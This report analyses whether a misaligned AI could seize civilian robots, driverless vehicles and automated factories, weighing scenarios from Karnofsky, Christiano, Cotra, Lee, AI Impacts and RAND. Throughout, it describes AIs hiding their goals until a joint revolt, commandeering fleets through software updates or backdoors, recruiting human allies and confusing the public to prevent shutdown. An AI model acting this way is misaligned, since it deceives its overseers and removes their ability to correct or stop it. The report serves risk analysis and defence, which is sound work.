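# Civilian robots, driverless vehicles and automated factories as capacity a misaligned AI could seize

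## Three ways an AI could gain physical power

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers fear that such a system, if capable enough, would try to end human control over society. It would need physical means to do this, and one possible source is civilian automation, meaning machines outside the armed forces that act on the physical world under software control. Companies, households and utilities already own such machines, including driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse and factory robots, humanoid robots (machines with a roughly human body, arms and hands) and the control systems of the electricity grid. Researchers disagree about whether an AI could seize enough of them to matter, and about what it could do with them.

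Developers train AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways a wrong goal can arise. First, the goal developers set may be a poor stand-in for the one they intend. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading them but no more accurate. Second, a model may learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

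None of those examples involves seeking power. The expectation that a misaligned AI would seek it rests on an argument called instrumental convergence, which is that an agent will usually do better, whatever its objective, if it has more resources, its own operation is secure and nobody interferes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that bear on this argument, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability, and gave six of the eight properties the same grade. The two available studies of autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running unaided, had conflicting results. Most of the experiments took place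 in artificial settings, with models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Even an AI with a motive to seek power could fail because it lacked the means.

### Why software would need machines

An AI model needs a computer to run it, and large models run in industrial-scale facilities. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the electricity demand of AI data centres at tens to hundreds of megawatts per site, and they also need cooling, water and fast network links. The supply chain for new chips has several bottlenecks. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names ASML for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC for advanced manufacturing and packaging, and a small group of Korean and American firms for high-bandwidth memory. A surplus at one stage, such as memory, cannot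 make up for a shortage at another, such as lithography machines.

People could also switch off or blow up the computers that AIs run on. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman says that even if AIs had secretly taken control of their servers, humans could physically destroy those servers until the AIs had either a base that could survive without people or control of human society. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that if most servers are in a few areas, people could easily reduce the number of AIs in open revolt. The AIs would therefore first need property where they could safely run servers and factories, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters".

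*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that once finance, logistics, medicine or critical infrastructure rely on an AI system, an organisation can still have the legal authority and physical access to stop it but no workable alternative to it. Independent fallback systems and staff who remember how to do the work would make stopping it easier. Such dependence could delay a shutdown, perhaps for a long time, but dependence alone would not keep a power station in repair.

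In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power, industry and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Even to keep running, such a population would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace its power supply, buildings and hardware. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build new power sources. Being able to do this work is not enough to meet the definition. If people still ran the power plants, AIs that could run them through robots might struggle to build those robots in time once the people were gone.

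An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either. An AI that only ruled over people would need less, and Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could hold firm control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, also considers weaker milestones, based on how many people a given AI population would still need and whether those people would need expert skills or could follow instructions through an earpiece. Cotra and Lee differ by decades on when AI might become fully self-sufficient.

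### Weapons, civilian machines or new industry

An AI that wanted physical power could seize weapons, take over civilian machines or build an industry of its own. In Shulman's scenario, AIs seize weapons without a battle because a government has already handed much of its military to AI-run systems, which one day do not carry out an order. Karnofsky likewise supposes that widely used AIs might already be operating drones and other military equipment, which would make it fairly simple for them to defend a piece of territory.

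A misaligned AI could also take over civilian machines. Karnofsky expects businesses to put AI in charge of large numbers of cars and robots because this is profitable. Shulman observes that a country with a big robotic industry would be exposed even if it built no formal military, since AI would be operating the industry anyway. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under hostile control.

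Such a takeover can involve two steps, commandeering and retasking. Commandeering is taking control of existing machines against their owners' will. An AI may have to break into a system to do this, but one that already runs a fleet on its owner's behalf only has to stop obeying. The ease of commandeering therefore depends largely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls access and permissions, the channels through which a system can act and the actions that people have authorised it to take. Retasking is making a machine or factory do a job other than the one it was set up for. An AI might commandeer a bottling plant in an afternoon, but it could only bottle drinks there until it retasked the plant.

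Building new industry avoids both problems, but the AI would have little to start with. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that many routes to AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure, and describes a loop in which robot factories build more robot factories. Whole sets of factories would copy themselves collectively, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines, without any single robot copying itself.

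In practice the options overlap. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, superintelligent AI systems invest heavily in robotics, and the car industry converts its plants to make robots, much as factories switched to military goods in wartime. If an AI did this without the owners' consent, it would be commandeering existing plants and retasking them to build new industry.

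Seizing existing machines seems faster than building new ones. Forethought roughly estimates that a self-replicating robot stock would take on the order of a year to double for the first time, assuming plentiful AI labour skilled enough to direct the machines. Seizing machines would avoid that delay if an AI could take control of many makes under many owners at about the same time. However, Shulman thinks that AIs with abundant thinking power and little equipment would favour actions that depend more on knowledge than on large stocks of physical goods. On that view, robots would become useful later in a takeover, after other methods had prepared for their use.

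Weapons offer the most force at the start because they are designed for it. It is unclear how much civilian machines could do against people who fight back, or how soon new industry could produce arms, though presumably it could. Weapons seem the least useful for production, since a captured tank can't make anything. A captured factory might, though perhaps nothing that an AI needs.

Protection depends on how well the present owners guard a machine against capture and how well an AI could hold it afterwards. Armed forces guard weapons with fences and strict procedures. Civilian machines are in streets, warehouses and homes, where an owner could reach them and disconnect the battery. An AI would need property for a new industrial site, and Karnofsky suggests that human allies might rent or buy it so that it belonged to people on paper.

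People would notice at once if a fleet stopped obeying, so an AI that commandeers machines may get only one attempt before people start disconnecting them. A construction programme is also visible from the first day, but it might alarm nobody. In one of Shulman's scenarios, people build the factories and robots themselves, believing their AI systems are safe, and discover the truth only when it is too late to object. The options may differ more in how much secrecy an AI would need, and for how long, than in how fast they are.

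### Coercing people and producing goods

An AI could use a captured machine to coerce people or to produce goods. Coercion means using threats, injury or obstruction to make people do something or keep them from doing it. Production means making things such as electricity, spare parts, chips and more robots, and keeping equipment running. Vermeer and colleagues list only coercive effects for hijacked robots, from intimidation through violence to catastrophic damage. The tasks Cotra lists for a self-sufficient AI, from mining quartz to building power sources, are all production.

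Few machines are good at both coercing people and building or repairing things. A driverless car can block a road but cannot replace a failed transformer. A welding arm bolted to a factory floor can join steel but cannot threaten anyone outside its cell. Humanoid robots are the obvious possible exception, because their makers intend them to work in places built for people, but how well they can do so is an empirical question.

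Disruption is the easiest form of coercion for a machine, which only has to stop or get in the way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. Such disruption is serious for the people affected but much less useful to an AI that needs power, parts and human labour, because a stalled economy would cut off all three. Evidence that captured machines could do great damage is therefore poor evidence that they could sustain the AI that captured them. Likewise, a factory's output is almost no evidence of whether its robots could keep the police out.

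### The layers of an automated machine

What an AI gains by taking over a machine depends on which part of the system it controls. The lowest layer is the machine, with its motors, tools and sensors. Stanford's *Robotics* (2026) describes a robot as an engineered physical entity that can sense itself or the world around it. A local controller, usually a small computer in or beside the machine, turns instructions into signals to the motors. Site or fleet software sits above the controllers and assigns jobs, plans routes and distributes updates. People maintain the system by clearing jams, replacing worn parts, restarting whatever crashes and switching off whatever misbehaves. Controlling one layer does not necessarily mean controlling the others. An intruder in a fleet's dispatch software might be able to send every vehicle to the wrong address but not change how any of them brakes.

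Plant engineers try to keep these layers apart. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, covers programmable systems that act on the physical environment, from factory controls to transport and building systems. It recommends a layered network with the most critical communications in the most secure layer, and separate logins for the office and plant networks. It also says operators should be able to step down from full automation to manual operation when something goes wrong. Where a controller has a physical key switch, NIST advises leaving it in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device. Owners may not follow this advice, and NIST acknowledges that industrial systems are much less isolated than they used to be, as companies have connected them to business networks and added remote access.

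### A simple accounting

Arguments about captured machines often start from how many there are. A count is only the first of four numbers that matter:

**usable capacity = number of machines × share an AI could command × share it could retask × share still working after a given time**

The formula is original to this report and is meant to keep the four factors separate. It can't be used to make predictions until someone assigns each factor a value.

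Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a country has one million mobile robots. An AI could command 50% of them and retask 40% of those, and 30% of the retasked robots would still be running after six months. That leaves 60,000 usable machines. If only 1% of the commanded robots could do the new job, with the other figures unchanged, the total would drop to 1,500. Doubling the number of robots would raise it only to 3,000. Even if the AI commanded all two million robots and none broke down, it would have 20,000 usable machines, a third of the original figure.

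Each share must be a fraction of the machines that passed the previous step, because averages for the whole stock can mislead. The robots that are easiest to command may be the newest and most connected models, which could also be the easiest to retask or the quickest to fail without their maker's support. Each job also needs its own estimate. The share of driverless cars that an AI could retask may be close to 100% for blocking roads, but it is zero for mending power lines.

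Even this product overstates what the AI could manufacture. Making a robot or a chip takes many kinds of machine working together, and 60,000 spare delivery robots cannot make up for one missing kind of machine tool.

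## The view that deployed robots are ready-made capacity

People who hold this view expect that businesses will put AI in charge of machines long before anything goes wrong, and that a misaligned AI would therefore not need to build robots or hack into them.

### AI already at the controls

Karnofsky described such a world in 2022, in the Cold Takes essay. The AIs in it are no cleverer than people, but there are a great many of them. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than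 100 to 1. Businesses put the copies to work throughout the economy, including in cars and robots. Karnofsky thinks this is likely, though the essay's argument does not depend on it.

Until they see a chance of winning together, the AIs mostly behave well, and people keep giving them more to do. Karnofsky compares this to the period before a revolution, when would-be rebels avoid isolated attacks that would fail. Once the conflict starts, some machines work for the AIs, and others stop being useful to people, which also weakens the human side. People can shut down any AI they catch helping the revolt, but they may then get little use out of robots that needed an AI to run them. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could work with people, some of them unwitting, to manufacture robots with back doors, hidden means of control that would give an AI control of the robots before buyers received them.

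In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, imagines AI systems that design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, design and operate robots, and write most of the world's code, all before anything bad happens. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people can no longer follow the details. Christiano does not consider it a bold claim that these systems could take over if they all wanted to. He thinks they could also do so in his optimistic futures, where people have made sure beforehand that they would not try.

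Christiano suggests that systems with different owners and different jobs could all rebel at once because developers might train the most capable systems in similar ways and so give them the same flaw. While a joint takeover is impossible, any system that misbehaves loses, because the others stop it or report it. Once a joint takeover could succeed, rebelling becomes a reasonable strategy for each system if the others rebel too. A war could move the systems from obeying to rebelling, and so could a few visible defections that encouraged the rest. If this is right, an AI revolt would gain either a large share of the machines together or hardly any, without having to break into each make separately.

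Christiano put the chance of outcomes like this at "tens of percent". In 2023 he thought that people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system then in use turned against them.

Christiano and others have since described different scenarios. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China, competing with each other, each build a vast autonomous army, and the armies then seize power. Those machines are weapons, but people still build them and hand them over willingly. Christiano's recent scenario depends little on robots. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November 2026, he puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario as one in which AIs gain control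 of the company that made them, then of internet infrastructure, and then overthrow the government. Christiano also expects such AIs to recruit human allies and to confuse the public about who is to blame when a government tries to shut them down, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

An AI that took over soon could use only today's robots, while one that took over later could use many more. The argument about deployed robots therefore matters most to people who expect AI to take power slowly or late.

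### RAND's count and the single software update

Vermeer and colleagues focus on AI-run machines, which Karnofsky and Christiano treat as part of the background. In their RAND paper, published in September 2025, they begin by adding up market figures for autonomous mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. They find that the worldwide total far exceeds the US federal workforce, including the armed forces and their reserves. They conclude that robots operating in the United States will vastly outnumber the officials whose job is to oversee them and protect the public.

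The comparison is weaker than it looks. It sets machines worldwide against the employees of one government, and it partly relies on sales figures rather than counts of machines in use. It counts a small drone the same as a lorry, and its listed inputs leave out the fixed arms that do much of the work in factories. The count is a poor guide to who would win a fight, though it does show how few officials there would be to inspect each machine.

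The paper's warning about a single software update rests on two possible attacks. An attacker could install malicious code on a robot, or send malicious instructions to the AI model that controls it, which would then use its own intelligence to carry them out. If many robots shared a weakness, one attack could reach them all. The paper compares a hijacked robot to an insider threat, the security term for a trusted person who turns against an organisation, because the robot is already inside the home or workplace. It also raises the concern that if Chinese firms became America's main suppliers of robots, China could gain such insiders on a large scale.

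The paper sorts the possible effects by attacker and severity:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | Continuing campaign | Insurgency | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
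| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

The paper's table has no row for misaligned AI, but its text says that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, could coordinate the largest attacks as a hostile state might. The paper is mainly about people who misuse robots, so readers have to extend its argument to an AI acting on its own behalf.

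In the worst case described, many kinds of hijacked machine attack one region's infrastructure while others keep the emergency services away. People die, the country loses fuel and shipping capacity, and nobody trusts robots afterwards. Repairs may be slow because robots had taken over the work and few trained people remain. This would be a national disaster but not the end of humanity. Vermeer considers human extinction through AI possible but highly unlikely, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

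### Why general-purpose robots are riskier

A hijacker can only use the abilities a robot has, and values the same ones that buyers do. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and conclude that general-purpose robots are riskier than specialised ones. They are most concerned about a robot that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run an AGI model on its own computer.

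This argument concerns the retaskable share in the previous section's accounting. If the machines an AI commands are specialised, that share stays low however many there are. General-purpose robots could raise it a great deal, because their makers intend them to switch jobs.

The paper's count and its worst case involve different machines. Drones, driverless cars and warehouse vehicles make up the count, and few of them can handle objects skilfully. The robots in the worst case were still rare when the paper was written, and it describes the humanoid market as nascent. Millions of existing machines could block, crash or spy, but millions of machines that could do almost anything are still a forecast.

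### RAND's remedies and their cost

The paper arranges its remedies as a pyramid, with safe design at the base, security rules in the middle and law at the top. Much of the design advice comes from a cybersecurity principle called least functionality, which means giving a system only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never picks anything up should have no arms, and no robot should have stronger motors, more sensors or a faster processor than its work demands. Vermeer and colleagues argue that a robot without the computing power to run a large AI model would be less useful to an attacker who had such a model. Limiting computing power helps only if the robot is also hard to control from outside, since a model on a distant server could otherwise send it instructions.

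The paper therefore also proposes limits on communication. Robots would receive wireless signals only from authorised sources, and would take software updates only while parked and plugged in at an authorised charging station. The update rule would stop anyone from reprogramming robots over the air in the middle of a job. It would do less against a bad update from the manufacturer, which could still reach each robot the next time it charged.

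Some wireless links would be compulsory. An encrypted channel would let authorised people steer a robot away from danger. Robots would also have receivers for signals that keep them away from vulnerable places or trigger a safe shutdown. During a shutdown, a robot would avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go somewhere safe to await repair. A drone can't stop in mid-air, so it would need a place to land or, failing that, a place to crash without killing anyone. Each receiver is also a possible way in for an attacker, and anyone who could forge the shutdown signal could disable a fleet.

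Other proposed rules would limit combinations of abilities. Civilian robots could not carry weapons, and civilian sales of armed, generally capable robots running AGI would be banned everywhere. The most capable unarmed robots might be banned in sensitive places and carefully regulated elsewhere. Specialised machines would need few rules, though even robot vacuum cleaners would be kept out of the Oval Office.

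Most of these measures target intruders and would do little about the AI that Karnofsky and Christiano describe, which already has its owner's permission to run the machines. Two of the paper's suggestions do apply to that case. One would keep AGI out of the systems that control mobile robots and use narrower AI for navigation and tasks. The other would stop AGI from writing or installing robot controllers unless a person authorised and supervised the work. These rules would probably be among the most expensive to adopt, because the makers of general-purpose robots hope to sell machines that can work out unfamiliar jobs by themselves.

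Vermeer and colleagues find few if any "no regrets" options, meaning restrictions that would be worth having even if the danger never arrived. They expect the benefits of robots to exceed the risks in most settings, and think that existing security practice could reduce those risks if companies applied it properly. Bans would be hard to enforce because some makers would ignore them, others would design around the wording, and inspectors could not keep up with so many machines. Vermeer and colleagues want a dedicated institution to manage these trade-offs, as aviation agencies do for air travel, and they want work on it to start while robot designs are still easy to change.

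### The argument, premise by premise

The paper takes it for granted that somebody would want to attack. For criminals and hostile states this needs no defence, while for a misaligned AI it depends on the arguments about power-seeking in the previous section. Given a willing attacker, the case has six premises:

1. **There are, or soon will be, very many robots.** The authors support this with market data and forecasts, which have the weaknesses described above.
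2. **AI will be able to operate them well.** They offer partial evidence, including early robot foundation models, which are large AI models trained on varied data to control robots. They also concede that many technical problems remain and that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.
3. **An attacker can get into them.** The support is general. Robots contain networked computers, and researchers have long studied how to secure such systems. The paper describes no real case in which someone hijacked a fleet.
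4. **One attack can reach a large share of them at once.** This is an assumption. The authors say only that an adversary "could conceivably" exploit a flaw common to many robots.
5. **The captured robots can do what the attacker wants.** The authors argue for this from what robots can physically do, without tests. It is easy to accept for blocking a road and much harder for general physical work.
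6. **People cannot regain control in time.** The paper assumes this in its worst cases.

The second premise looks stronger in late 2026 than it did when the paper appeared. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is as late as 2040, expects that within the next year AI will control robots at roughly human speed in simple tasks such as folding laundry, though these are much easier than repairing a power line.

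A RAND exercise gives some evidence on the sixth. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure controls had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

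In every run the participants wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they rated the government's ability to do so as poor. They did not know which machines were in use or most at risk, and they would have needed help from many companies, some of them abroad. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker might already control the software. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials; the rest were analysts. Their doubts are reasonable evidence that the United States has no plan for such a crisis, but not that the crisis could happen, because the scenario's designers had decided in advance that the attack would succeed.

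The view depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least support. If one attack reached only a single maker's vehicles in one country, the number of robots worldwide would hardly matter. Christiano suggests that AIs sharing a flaw could revolt together, which would also reach many machines at once, but this too is conjecture.

If each of the six premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26%. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, makes this kind of objection to stories of military takeover, including ones where an AI seizes automated factories to make its own weapons. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, accepts that an AI might overcome any single obstacle but doubts that it would overcome them all.

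The premises are probably not independent, however, because an AI skilled enough to operate many kinds of robot would presumably also be good at finding flaws in their software. Another reply, from Christiano, is that one could remove almost any part of the takeover story and some risk would remain. This is a fair defence of the claim that AI might take over, but it doesn't support the claim that civilian robots would help it do so, since every route that works without them makes them less important.

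### Harm without production

Even if all six premises are true, they show only that captured robots can do damage. Vermeer and colleagues barely discuss what such robots could make or maintain. They come closest when they warn about a shortage of human repair workers and propose a ban on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. Smith and colleagues ran an exercise in which AI agents take control of factories, but the published summary does not cover what the agents produce there. This focus on damage is reasonable in papers about national security, which aim to prevent harm.

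Karnofsky does give robots productive work, such as constructing military equipment at the AI headquarters. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, suggests a more specific role, with an AI using humanoid robots "not as weapons but as operators of human machinery". A humanoid that could work a lathe or drive a digger would let an AI use much of the equipment that people now operate by hand, including machines with no network connection. In the post, though, the AI still has to build up its robotic infrastructure, and it is most exposed to attack while doing so.

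## The view that captured machines are useless without people

One can accept that an AI might seize many machines at once but doubt that it would gain much, because machines jam, run down and wear out, and people currently keep them running. Without people, the share of machines still working after a given time, which is the last factor in the first section's accounting, would fall towards zero however large the other factors were.

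Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would cut its output by 100%, as has always been true. The figure presumably refers to lasting output, since a solar farm would still generate power the next morning. Even heavily mechanised sectors such as farming depend on people in this way. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, yet the machines would harvest nothing if the farmers disappeared. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which a sector's machines could produce anything at all by themselves, however slowly.

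### The AI Impacts argument

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replies that everyone dying at once would probably doom the AI too, because in a world like today's it would destroy the system that sustained the AI.

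The argument has four premises. Data centres take electricity from a grid, and people run its power plants. Many parts of that system can break, and people help to make the replacements. The chips that run AI models last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on a few key firms at each step of chipmaking. Finally, engineers carry much of the knowledge involved in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

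Some of these dependencies would affect an AI sooner than others. If every chip lasted exactly six years and the seized chips ranged evenly from new to six years old, half would still work after three years. A power failure would stop all of them at once. Chipmaking may be the hardest of these jobs to learn, but it is also the least urgent, and an AI that could keep the power on would have years to learn it.

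One of the four objections AI Impacts answers is that a capable enough AI could work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but says the AI could be confident of this only after testing its skills, and that killing everyone first would risk its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce that risk but not remove it, because most people have such hands and still find these jobs hard to learn.

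The AI could instead test its skills beforehand. To do that, it would have to make chips or maintain its own grid, which AI Impacts thinks people would notice much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. But if companies were already using AI to run chip factories and power plants for profit, the AI could practise there without raising suspicion.

A third possibility is that the AI would enslave or persuade the people with the necessary skills until it had learned to do their work. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries, and that this seems much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. But these people already do this work for their employers, and an AI that controlled those employers might only have to keep paying the workers.

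The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI with long-term goals would care, because it would have to survive to pursue them, while an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, so an AI might too.

AI Impacts claims both that the machines would stop and that an AI would therefore hold back. The second claim requires the AI to understand that it depends on people. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the same post under its full title, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), imagines an AI too weak to think this through. It seizes computers, communications and power, with terrible results for people, and later needs a repair that nobody is available to make. The machines then become useless,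 but too late to prevent the harm.

A commenter on the AI Impacts site agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but complains that the post misses "obvious partial mitigations" because its author never tries to solve the problems as an AI would. The commenter doesn't name any, but one on LessWrong suggests several: the AI might keep a fraction of the population alive to do the work, find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or start with enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to repair and expand the rest. It could also run fewer copies of itself and save the idle chips as spares.

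The complaint is fair, because the post treats dependence as nearly all or nothing. None of these measures would make an AI independent, but each would give it more time, and it could combine them. For example, a small staff at the power stations would deal with the most urgent problem while the existing chips lasted. But most of these measures take preparation, which people might notice, and nobody has shown that there is a much simpler way to make good chips.

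### Lee and Cotra on self-sufficient AI

The AI Impacts argument applies only while AI depends on people, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how long that will be. In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Lee gives a median of 50 years until AI is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. He puts the chance that this happens within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years, and writes in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five.

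Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about a technology that would leave an AI with little use for captured vehicles. Cotra considers a route in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability, while Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop.

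Lee doubts both the abilities and the durability of robots. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard, and human hands have far better touch and control. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee thinks that even after someone builds a robot with all the necessary abilities, making 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones would take another 10 to 20 years. He came to expect such delays from reporting on sidewalk delivery robots and driverless cars.

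Lee's point about repair is partly economic, since nobody will buy a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. But an AI trying to survive would not need to make a profit, and Lee grants that if it needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could put up with weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing them. The limit would then be physical. If a robot works for *T* days between breakdowns and each repair takes *R* robot-days of labour, including making the parts, then repairs use up *R*/*T* of the robots' working time. With weekly breakdowns and two-day repairs, that is 2/7, or about 29%. With weekly breakdowns and repairs that each took more than seven robot-days, the robots could not keep up. High repair costs are therefore a good reason to expect few humanoids for an AI to capture, but a weaker reason to think it could not maintain those it captured.

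His point about the last 1% of each job is harder to answer. Lee says that for most tasks, a simple robot can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid if a person puts a box of parts beside it. Companies will therefore automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand the whole operation. If people's share of the work fell from 10% to 1% while output rose tenfold, the plant would still need as much human labour as before.

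The remaining work is also scattered. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, move through crawl spaces to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when the machinery there can't handle a task. An AI that captured every specialised robot would still lack workers for the jobs those robots can't do. General-purpose robots might do those jobs, and Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

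Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing robots more useful, including any that an AI had captured. If Lee is right about hands and motors, a more capable AI would gain much less from the same machines.

### The vanished semiconductor workers

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone who worked in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it's quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have very specific knowledge, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a certain problem, and the textbooks don't cover all of it. Knowledge that people use but have not written down is called tacit knowledge.

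The survivors in the thought experiment would still have skilled hands, working power stations and every other industry, all of which an AI might lack after killing everyone. But they would also have a disadvantage, because each new engineer has to learn the work separately, while one AI could pass on what it learned to every copy. The estimate of "decades" is a guess by someone who says he doesn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view on what limits it.

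Cotra has two answers. The first is that companies will already have trained AI on this tacit knowledge, because automating what the Taiwanese workers do is profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and improves based on the scores it receives. The second is that AI may become so good at learning in general that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment. She expects AI to be much better in both respects within ten years.

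The first answer works best for the most valuable jobs. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chipmaking relies on many thousands of components from further up the supply chain, where there may be less incentive to automate. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do that work, so the answer depends on machines that are not yet very useful. The second answer needs no earlier training on the job, but trial and error takes time, and the AI would need electricity throughout. This answer works well for chips, which fail over years, but less well for a grid that might fail much sooner.

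Even on Cotra's faster timeline, a dangerous period could come before AI is self-sufficient. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to do AI research better without people than with them before machines can make power equipment and chips unaided. During that period, an AI could be far better than people at research but still need them to keep its power on.

### RAND's four abilities

RAND reached a similar conclusion about dependence in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer, who also led RAND's work on hijacked robots, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it against nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

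- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. The fourth matters because a catastrophe that killed most people would leave survivors in isolated places, and the AI would have to keep acting against them after society had begun to collapse. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's view that, in one scenario, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

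This version of the argument avoids a weakness in the AI Impacts post because it does not require the AI to value its own survival. Even an AI willing to die would fail if it stopped working before it had finished. It would still have killed a great many people. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. The study is compatible with RAND's warning about hijacked robots, because those robots need to work only long enough to do damage.

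The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND tested the wrong thing, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing the whole population. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The group argues that an AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

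The Dutch example is a poor measure of how much force an AI would need, because a large army was invading the country at the time. The objection is stronger on the order of events. If an AI takes control first, it can keep people working while it builds machines to replace them, so it never has to survive the sudden collapse that RAND and AI Impacts describe.

### Takeovers that keep people at work

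The case for dependence is therefore strong against an AI that kills everyone soon, but much weaker against one that leaves people in their jobs. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, imagines a rogue AI taking over the software of an Amazon warehouse. The workers already pick and pack items as the system directs, so they might carry on without noticing any change, and the maintenance staff would presumably keep coming in too. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how an AI could get from this kind of disruption to taking over the world. That is a fair objection, but it is about whether the captured machines would be enough for a takeover, and in this example they keep working.

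The argument also matters less if an AI needs the machines only briefly. An AI that used vehicles to block roads for two weeks while it took power by other means could succeed even if they all broke down in the third week. The vehicles would still need charging and some attention during those two weeks, so a short campaign would reduce the AI's dependence on people without removing it.

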